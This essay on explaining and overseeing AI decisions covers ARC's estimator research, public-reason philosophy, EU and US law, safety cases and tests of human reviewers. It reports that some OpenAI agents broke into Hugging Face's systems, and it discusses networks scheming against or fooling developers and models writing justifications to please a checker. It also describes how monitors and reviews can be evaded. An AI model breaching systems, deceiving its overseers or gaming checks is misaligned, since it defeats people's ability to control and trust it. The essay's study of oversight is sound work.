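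Rao treats the model as a function f that assigns an output to every input, and the explanation as a function g that tries to predict those outputs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g on a fixed universal computer. The *complexity gap theorem* is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof is that if f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

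The theorem guarantees only one disagreement between a system and a simpler explanation of it. Imagine a program that accepts even numbers and rejects odd ones, except for a thousand random exceptions among the first trillion numbers. "It accepts even numbers" is far simpler than the program and wrong about only one in a billion of those numbers. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on the theorem, points out that the disagreements may lie entirely outside the inputs a system receives in use. This is reassuring for a medical scanner, as long as the kinds of patients it scans don't change, but less so where someone may be looking for the exceptions or where the exceptions are what worries the overseer. If the bank's system follows commissions, the explanation "It acts in the customer's interest" would still correctly predict its choices for 90 of the 100 customers.

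The length of a program is also a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. AlphaZero learned to play board games by playing against itself. An ARC researcher observes, in an account of the centre's research, that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reconstruct the whole network. By Rao's measure, these make a short and perfect explanation, but they would not help anyone see why AlphaZero made a particular move.

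Finally, the theorem concerns explanations that predict the output for every input. An explanation of one decision can be much simpler. If a model's output changes slowly, "the score is about 0.3" is accurate for applications close enough to Steve's. Rao claims a similar result for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof omits the information needed to record the different outputs within them. Even in a small neighbourhood, a statement can predict Steve's score well without explaining why he got it.

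### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC's programme avoids Rao's limit because it doesn't require explanations to be simpler than the model. The explanations described in ARC's *Competing with sampling* are written in a formal language and could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. A program called an *estimator* would read the explanation and calculate how often the network does something catastrophic.

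Suppose the network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. All three hold together on one input in 10¹⁸, so someone testing random inputs would need about that many to see a catastrophe. An estimator given the three conditions could measure how often each one holds, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

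ARC aims to estimate every network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the network's output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network's list of weights, that would let an estimator match this accuracy in about the same computing time. The estimator has to be accurate on average over many questions about the network, because an explanation could contain the answer to any single question.

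It must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that the network will behave on untried inputs as it did on tried ones. Suppose a network takes one of 1,048,576 possible inputs, a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, and 100 trials all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation of the network's behaviour would put it at 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. This is absurdly cautious for most purposes, but ARC doesn't want good behaviour on some inputs to count as evidence about the rest, because training has shaped the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them.

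A separate program would write the explanation while monitoring the network's training, and neither people nor the estimator would have to verify it. The accuracy guarantee would hold on average over training runs. ARC expects that verification could multiply the computing time by the number of weights, or by a billion for a network with a billion weights. Without verification, an overseer would have to trust the program that wrote the explanation. In the work of Gross and colleagues, by contrast, a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee.

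The programme now has its first results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a program that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, without running the network. The program calculates averages, variances and correlations for each layer from those of the layer before. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling. But these networks have random weights and have not been trained. The paper compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder. ARC has opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the method for random networks.

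Training gives a network structure, and someone has to find that structure and pass it to the estimator. ARC's researcher writes that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. One reason to watch the training is that looking at the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also warns that an explanation of a network's performance could leave out the network's scheming against its developers, if the scheming contributes nothing to that performance. Someone at ARC replied that the team had much clearer answers in 2026, but that the critic may not find them comforting.

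ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which is close to what the bank's auditor wants to know. Its researcher says nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

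If ARC succeeded, the auditor could learn how often the bank's system puts commissions ahead of customers, but she would have no explanation she could read. She would rely on the estimator, on the program that monitored the training, and on whoever wrote the formal definition of a customer's interest.

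## Who is owed reasons they can understand, according to political philosophy and law?

The auditor might settle for a reliable estimate of how often the bank's system goes wrong, since her job is to find that out. But the customer whose savings it moved can't learn from an error rate whether the decision about her was wrong, or what to say if she wants to object.

People are owed reasons even for correct decisions, because they need the reasons to find out which decisions were wrong. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applications for a benefit and 950 of the refusals are correct. Nobody can pick out the other 50 in advance, so the office has to give reasons to all 1,000 applicants. The official who signs the refusals also needs reasons, because she may have to defend those decisions before a tribunal.

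On this argument, reasons are a way of correcting mistakes, so they matter less as a system becomes more accurate. Some political philosophers think institutions owe people reasons even for correct decisions, because nobody may exercise power over others without giving them a way to question it.

### Three standards for a public reason

The idea of *public reason* is that political power needs a justification that the people living under it can accept, although they disagree about religion and morality. John Rawls gave the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Kevin Vallier, another political philosopher, distinguishes three standards that such a justification might have to meet:

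- A reason is *intelligible* if members of the public can see that it counts as a reason for the person who offers it, by that person's own standards.
- It is *accessible* if they can see that it counts as a reason for that person by standards everyone shares.
- It is *shareable* if, by those shared standards, it counts as a reason for everyone.

If a councillor wants shops to close on Sundays because her scripture commands a day of rest, her reason is intelligible, because her neighbours can see that it is a reason for her by her own standards. It isn't accessible, because shared standards such as logic and observation give the scripture no special authority, and so it isn't shareable either. If she instead owns a shop and wants Sundays off without losing trade to her rivals, her reason is accessible, because anyone can see why it matters to her, but it isn't shareable, because her rivals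 have no reason to protect her trade. Shop workers' need for a regular day off has a better claim to be shareable.

Vallier defends only intelligibility, partly because the stricter standards would stop many religious citizens from relying on their own convictions. His use of "accessible" has little to do with how hard a reason is to follow. For example, we can prove that 8,051 is composite by showing that 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves remainder 2,274 when divided by 8,051. Most people can't follow this proof, but it could still be accessible in his sense because it rests on arithmetic that everyone accepts.

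People can also use shared standards to judge the reason "We use this system because it made fewer mistakes than our staff in a fair trial," even if nobody knows how the system works. Much of the philosophical debate about AI is over whether such a reason is enough.

### A strong duty to explain

Jocelyn Maclure (2021) wants a law requiring organisations to show they can explain and justify any automated decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He argues that public reason requires reasons people can scrutinise, and that AI researchers can't translate a piece of a system's code into justifications in ordinary language. Da Silva (2023) sets out this argument in order to criticise it in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*.

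Peters used his radiologist example to argue that human minds are opaque too. Maclure replies that this objection compares one brain with one network and leaves out the institutions around the brain. A judge may not know everything that influenced her decision, but she has to hear both sides and give her reasons. If the losing side appeals, a higher court can find fault with those reasons without knowing anything about her brain.

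Da Silva turns this reply against Maclure, because medical AI is also overseen by institutions. A new tool usually goes through clinical trials, an ethics board and a regulator's review of its safety and efficacy. In a public health system, officials may then decide whether to pay for it, and doctors who use it must follow professional guidelines. Each stage produces reasons for or against the tool that people can examine, even if no one can explain how it works.

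He therefore presents a dilemma. If public reason requires knowing how a tool works, it would also rule out lithium, which doctors have long prescribed without knowing precisely how it works. If it requires only good reasons for permitting the tool, an opaque tool can meet the requirement, and the argument no longer supports a duty to explain AI.

Da Silva also expects that a strict duty would do harm. It would exclude many deep-learning tools, including some of the most accurate, and he cites a study in which explanations made health workers more likely to follow bad advice. People can also sometimes find a tool's faults without an explanation. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors discovered racial bias in an opaque system that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care by comparing its scores with how ill the patients were.

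Lithium is a weaker precedent than it looks. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still say why she is prescribing it: her patient has bipolar disorder, and lithium has helped people with that condition in trials. If an opaque system recommends the drug, she may not be able to say even that. Da Silva could answer that researchers can test a system's recommendations as they test a drug, by checking whether patients do better when doctors follow them. That is a good answer when the result shows up in the patient's health.

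It is less convincing for rationing, where a system decides who gets treatment first. Da Silva thinks opaque systems could meet a widely used standard for rationing, developed by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. The standard requires public decisions, relevant reasons, a chance to appeal, and rules that guarantee all three. But a patient who learns only that she has a low priority doesn't know what to say in an appeal. She can ask for a review, but she can't point out that the system used an old test result unless she knows it did.

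Maclure's and Da Silva's positions are closer than they appear. Maclure suggests that having a person confirm a medical system's decisions might satisfy public reason. Da Silva defends at least the lower-risk opaque tools, but only if they pass strict tests before release and regular outside audits afterwards.

### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that those who use AI to exercise power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals whose cases they decide.

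Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Good results alone don't make exercising it permissible, except where the stakes are overwhelming. The powerful must also follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, and must have a right to decide that comes from the community's authorisation. He derives a *publicity requirement* from this: reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether both conditions hold.

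Lazar gives the example of a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 special litter constables at random. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter and says he is a constable, but he has no way to prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, even though it meant to and followed a fair procedure, because other people can't tell who was chosen.

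Since the explanation is for citizens in general, it can describe the whole system instead of each decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Lazar discusses, shows why describing the system can be more useful. An automated system sent people demands to repay benefits, using an income-averaging rule that the government had no right to apply. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the next six months. Averaging over the year's 26 fortnights gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she appears to have claimed money she wasn't entitled to. She might think this was a mistake in her case, but anyone who saw the rule would know that it would produce false debts for thousands of people.

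System-level explanations also take less work to produce, because one explanation can cover a million decisions. But they can't show that a system misread one person's record. For example, the system might apply a fair rule to an income figure that belongs to someone else.

### Would good results be enough?

Critics of explanation duties prefer to judge a system by its results. London would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Buijsman uses the same medical argument, as do Babic and colleagues. Lazar replies that this reasoning would also excuse a wise and kind dictator. He says people have good reason to overthrow such a ruler just because he is a dictator.

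He also argues that the medical example is so persuasive because researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. All three conditions are often missing elsewhere. No trial can establish who deserves a visa, for instance, and a company that ranks what people see online may profit from choices that are bad for them. This is the better of his two replies because it gives conditions under which results might be enough. A scanner that finds tumours comes close to meeting them, unlike a system that distributes welfare payments.

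Lazar argues that a good justification isn't enough without an explanation of what actually produced the decision, because a justification shows only that the decision was a good one. It doesn't show whether the decision-maker followed the rules or had the right to decide. People may also need an explanation most when nobody can justify the decision.

Lazar's view is harder to apply to systems that have to stay secret. If a tax office published how it selects returns for inspection, people could learn to avoid selection. Lazar suggests that the powerful can explain such systems, including an army's use of AI, to the public's representatives in private. But most citizens then have to trust those representatives, and can't determine for themselves whether the powerful are using their power properly. The arrangement works only if the representatives can understand the explanations, and someone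 still has to check whether they do.

His argument also applies unevenly to private companies. If a company enforces the law for the state, as platforms do when they remove pirated films, Lazar holds it to much the same standards as a public body. If it only does business with the state's permission, it must show it has that permission, but the rules of fair procedure may not apply. European data protection law makes no such exception for private companies.

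### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still automate such a decision if, for example, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, Article 22 lets the person contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

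In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU settled much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained the assessment properly. It had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and had sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, but the profile used against her had apparently indicated the opposite.

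When CK tried to enforce the Austrian ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what she should receive. He listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that are given the same value. He also wanted the firm to supply a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the information. The court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law requires.

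In 2022, Lazar called Europe's right to explanation "possibly spurious". The Court of Justice of the EU has since called it "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The judges examined the wording of Article 15, its context, and the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people use their right to contest a decision. They reasoned that people can't use that right fully unless they first understand the reasons for the decision.

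The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", and it must do so concisely and in a form the person can understand. Sending her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise or intelligible. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from this duty.

An explanation can be complete and correct and still fail the legal test if the person it concerns can't understand it. It must also be faithful, meaning that it describes what the company really did, but it doesn't have to show that the decision was a good one. A company with a crude scoring rule can comply by describing the rule clearly, and the customer can then challenge the rule.

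The Court of Justice of the EU suggested explaining a score by telling the person how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose a score starts at 60, rises by 4 for each year at the same address, and falls by 15 for an unpaid bill and by 10 for living in a certain district. A customer needs 55 points to get a contract. A woman who has spent three years at her address in that district and has one unpaid bill scores 60 + 12 − 15 − 10 = 47. The company can truthfully tell her that without the unpaid bill she would have scored 62 and got the contract. If the bill belongs to someone else with the same name, she now knows to dispute it.

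But she would also have got the contract if she had lived elsewhere, which would have given her 57 points, or if she had stayed at her address two years longer, which would have given her exactly 55. If the company had mentioned only the bill, its explanation would have been true but would have hidden the part of its rule that looks most like discrimination. The company would also have broken the law, because the judgment requires that she be able to understand which of her personal data it used, but she might never find out about the omission.

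The Viennese expert had tried to solve this problem. With his list, CK or someone helping her could have recalculated the score and checked whether the company's account was true. The Court of Justice asked for an explanation that was easier to understand but harder to check. It did say that CK could see the profile used against her, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score. It left her to check whether her personal data were correct through her separate right to see them. It didn't say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself.

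A court or regulator may be able to examine the details of an automated decision on a customer's behalf. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the further details CK wanted were trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied people access to such information. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that national law could not impose a general exclusion of this kind. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The official sees the details first and can ask an expert about them, while the customer may receive only a plain summary. The right to understand protects CK, while the authority has its own power to demand any information it needs for its work. Nothing in the judgment requires a company to make that material easy to read.

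### The EU's AI Act and the plans to change the GDPR

The EU's AI Act treats the two roles separately, and Article 14 covers overseers. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for credit, hiring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, ignore the output, and stop the system.

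This requirement falls well short of a right to see why each output is correct. An engineer could satisfy much of it with clear documentation, accurately reported error rates and a stop button. The experiments on overreliance also suggest that an overseer who knows about automation bias may still accept many wrong answers.

Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk system ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions made partly by a human. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her such a right, so a customer in CK's position would probably still rely on the GDPR.

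The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 will apply from the earlier date to uses such as credit and hiring, and from the later date to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and still appears to apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a company could argue that nobody can rely on it until the high-risk rules apply.

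The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that Steptoe describes as a significant change to the EU's approach to automated decisions. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft that circulated among member states in early 2026 appeared to drop those changes. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after its members agree theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing rules, as interpreted in CK's case, therefore still applied in November 2026.

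Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a proposal that could affect people who ask for explanations. Companies could treat a request as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention". The summary's example is a person who sends many similar requests only to cause harm. A request like CK's, made to challenge a refusal, doesn't fit that description.

### Reasons that American agencies must give

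American administrative law focuses more on the overseer. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. The agency in that case had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars without explaining why it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

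The reasons must also be the agency's own. Since the *Chenery* case of 1943, courts have judged a decision on the grounds the agency gave for it, not on better ones its lawyers thought of later. Judges don't usually ask what was in an official's mind, but in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed it wasn't the real one.

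Suppose a translator like Kim and Lee's writes a clear justification for an answer that another model reached in some other way. If officials study and adopt the justification before they decide, it is probably still the agency's own reason. If they ask for it only after someone has sued, it comes too late to count as the agency's reason.

The judges who read these reasons are seldom experts in the subject. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that courts often ask whether an agency's reasoning is plausible rather than whether it is correct. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical air pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, but judges still have to review scientific reasoning they may not understand.

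Caputo calls an agency's conduct *scrutable* if outsiders can understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision and tell who is responsible for it. He is worried because federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". He wants each agency to keep a file on every system it uses for a decision, recording the system's purpose, tests and versions. He also argues that some updates to a model change the rule the agency applies, so the agency should have to follow the procedure for changing a rule.

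Caputo himself points out that more paperwork won't necessarily help people understand. American law requires agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of a new rule's basis and purpose with the rule. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years and dealt with 700,000 comments to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and its explanation ran to 200 pages. A court could use those pages to check that the agency had answered the main objections, but few of the people the limit protects would read them to find out why it changed.

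## How could an accessibility requirement be enforced?

An enforceable rule has to specify who must understand the justification, how long the overseer has, which tools she may use, which level of access she needs, and what happens if the justification fails. A rule that agencies must "explain themselves clearly" leaves open who has to understand the explanation. Under that rule, the Environmental Protection Agency could defend a 200-page explanation as clear to an air-quality scientist, the parent of an asthmatic child could fairly call it unreadable, and the rule wouldn't settle the dispute.

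If a rule requires only that the safety proof for an insulin pump be understandable, the company that makes the pump can pick its own engineers as the readers. A better rule would name a diabetes doctor who didn't work on the pump, give her two hours with the proof, and withhold approval if she couldn't check its assumptions.

OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for security alerts. In July 2026, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded afterwards. Programs monitor how its most capable models use tools and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects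 them to pause the activity if they can't.

| | Insulin pump (invented rule) | OpenAI's security alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A diabetes doctor from outside the company | Safety, security and research teams |
| Time | Two hours | 30 minutes |
| Tools | The specification, the world model and a simulator | Automated investigators |
| Level of access | Checking each assumption | Telling a false alert from a real one |
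| If it fails | No approval | Staff pause the activity |

If OpenAI's staff can't tell within half an hour whether an alert is false, the activity stops, even if nobody has proved that the model did anything wrong. An engineer who wants to carry on could get around this rule by calling the alert false in the 29th minute without a good reason. OpenAI could make that harder by having someone else recheck a sample of those decisions. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

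### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries already have to justify their systems to people who didn't build them, and they do it with a *safety case*. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, quotes Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

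Comprehensibility and validity are separate requirements, but "valid" must have a looser meaning here than it does in logic. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that most safety arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The Ministry of Defence prefers deductive arguments where engineers can find them, then inductive ones, and finally appeals to expert judgement.

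Hawkins uses an insulin pump to illustrate how to build a safety case. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the engineers have to define "adequately safe" and "routine use". They then divide this claim into three, about low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A pump that never delivers insulin satisfied the company's specification, but it would fail the claim about high blood sugar. The engineers keep dividing the claims and recording their assumptions until every branch ends in evidence. After each division, they look for ways the argument could be wrong. Someone independent then reviews the whole case, and the engineers update it when the pump or its use changes.

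Hawkins also wants engineers to separate arguments about the danger itself, such as that the pump can't deliver a double dose, from reasons to trust the evidence, such as that qualified people ran the test. Engineers usually mix the two, which produces a long and often rambling document in which readers struggle to find the main argument. So a case's layout can make it hard to use even when nothing in it is false.

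The Ministry of Defence adapts the case to its readers. The official who approves it gets a short summary of how strong and complete the argument is, and a regulator gets much more technical detail. Someone who signs to *agree* a report confirms that it is a fair picture as far as they know, while the official who signs to *authorise* it accepts responsibility for the risks. An official who rejects independent advice has to explain why in writing, with evidence.

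Under the guidance, if the engineers can't show that the system is safe enough, their report should say so plainly, although the person responsible for using the system may still decide to use it. The defence regulator's sanctions range from a formal demand for corrections to withdrawing permission to operate the equipment. A case is never final, and people should keep trying to refute it. If they find good evidence against it, the military may have to take the system out of service.

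A signed safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Hawkins quotes the inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, which found that the Nimrod's safety case was "riddled with errors", missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft.

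### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems write safety cases too. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments, using the same three adjectives. The company wants a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but expects that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. At three minutes a page, a reviewer would need 15 hours to read 300 pages, not counting any time spent on the evidence.

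In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have adapted the method. Developers tend to write the case after they have built the model, and to argue that the model is safe to release because their tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but their main argument is that engineers made careful decisions from the start of the design. They wouldn't persuade anyone by saying only that their planes hadn't crashed in tests.

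Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that uses evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. The missing argument is a problem of accessibility as well as logic. Suppose a model fails all 40 hacking tasks in a test. To conclude anything about real attacks, a reader needs to know whether the tasks were as hard as real ones, whether the model was trying, and whether an attacker could improve it with better tools. If the developer leaves those steps out, she may not notice. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed missing steps far less often than contradictions.

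Their broader worry is "paper safety", where a safety case exists to confirm a decision somebody has already made. They don't want developers to give up on safety cases. They argue that researchers recommend the method because it has worked in other industries, which is a poor reason if those researchers leave out the parts that made it work.

That seems right, but one of those parts may be hard to apply to AI. An aircraft engineer can say what each component is for, whereas nobody chose a model's individual weights. Developers do choose its training data, rewards and safeguards, and can document those choices. But that record won't reassure readers much until someone can also show how the choices affect the model's behaviour.

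### OpenAI's rules for its own training

OpenAI has since moved the justification to an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before it or anyone else continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This demands less than a full safety case, which OpenAI calls only "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model.

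As written, the proposed review has strong enforcement measures. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, several senior managers would read the safety argument, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the argument in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented "the real versions" of them.

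OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks later the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This doesn't show whether the internal reviewers read their safety case badly, but it does suggest that their approval alone shouldn't be sufficient.

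### Planting errors to test the overseers

An organisation can plant errors to find out whether its reviewers understand what they approve. Someone outside the review team takes justifications known to be sound, puts a mistake into some of them, and mixes them all into the normal workload. The reviewers know that this happens, but not which justifications have been altered. The organisation records how many planted mistakes they catch and how many sound justifications they reject, and corrects the altered justifications before anyone acts on them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

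Here is an example with illustrative numbers. Suppose 5% of a system's justifications are wrong, and the test shows that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 justifications:

| | Good | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept | 855 | 20 |
| Reviewers reject | 95 | 30 |

Of the 875 justifications the reviewers accept, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%. The review cuts the error rate by slightly more than half, but the reviewers also reject 95 good justifications, about three for every error they catch. They would not meet a 2% limit on wrong acceptances.

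The 60% is only an estimate. If the organisation planted 50 errors and the reviewers caught 30, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%, and the share of wrong justifications among those accepted could be from 1.5% to 3%. An organisation that plants only ten errors a year will learn very little, because these ranges will be much wider.

Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, as with one of Roytburg and colleagues' models. If reviewers catch only 30% of real errors, 35 get through, and 3.9% of the accepted justifications are wrong. The best source of realistic errors to plant is probably the system's own past mistakes, including ones that reviewers missed.

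How often errors occur also affects how well reviewers catch them. Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors (2005) had people search images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test in which every second justification is faulty will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors when faults are rarer. Planting errors all year round is also likely to keep reviewers looking for mistakes, because they will find them regularly.

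The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how well OpenAI's vetoes might work. If three reviewers like these each read every justification independently, and any one of them can reject it, they accept only about 3 of the 50 wrong ones, which make up 0.5% of all those accepted. They also reject 257 good ones. But if the second and third reviewers simply trust the first, the three catch no more wrong justifications than one reviewer would alone.

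### What an overseer needs besides understanding

A reviewer can pass the test and still prevent little harm if managers overrule the rejections. Suppose managers release 100 of the 125 rejected justifications without regard to whether they are wrong. Then 44 of the 975 that go ahead are wrong, or 4.5%, which is only slightly better than the 5% with no review.

Planted errors mainly measure epistemic access, which is only one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Reviewers also need *causal power*, the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. An organisation can test for causal power by counting how often a reviewer's rejection took effect.

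*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the arrangement is at fault, not the person. A reviewer with 300 pages to read by Friday is in a similar position. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model on time may fully understand the case against releasing it and approve it anyway. OpenAI's plan to judge managers on their safety arguments is meant to help, but the same managers are presumably also responsible for training progress.

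Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They also divide the work among several overseers. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual results, a developer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Each needs a different justification. Highlighting a region of the scan helps the radiologist but is nearly useless to the developer, who needs error rates over thousands of patients. If an accessibility requirement names only "the overseer", the hospital could comply by giving an accessible justification to whichever of the three is easiest to satisfy.

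### Enforcing it in training

A developer can reward a model for justifications that a weaker checker can follow, as Kirchner and colleagues did. This training affects every justification the model writes, before any person sees one. The drawbacks are the legibility tax and the computation needed to train a checker.

A model can meet the requirement in form only, by writing justifications that suit the wrong reader. It learns to convince whatever checker supplies the reward, which is usually another model and not the doctor or judge who has to decide. If the checker and the decision-maker need different things, the justification will suit the checker. OpenAI's September guidelines would keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders, for much the same reason that Kirchner and colleagues gave for leaving it alone. A developer who follows that advice can reward clarity only in the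 final justification.

### Refusing what nobody can check

A stricter rule would reject any conclusion whose justification the overseer can't check. A journal, for example, could refuse any theorem that lacks a Lean proof and a specification that a referee has confirmed. This rule requires no change to the model, and it gives submitters a strong reason to make their work checkable. But it also rejects correct answers that fail the test, including those of the accurate but opaque medical tools that Da Silva defends.

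If a form has to say "checked" before work can continue, someone under pressure will tick it without checking. People can also comply by narrowing the claim until it is easy to check. A company that can't show its model is safe might instead prove that the model refuses 500 particular requests, and let readers assume that it is safe in general.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar for whole models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. Common limits would also apply to a company's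 rivals, so it would not fall behind by stopping alone. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. The main measure of ability would be how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's figures for this come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a company could stay under a limit by changing how it measures.

### Independent audit

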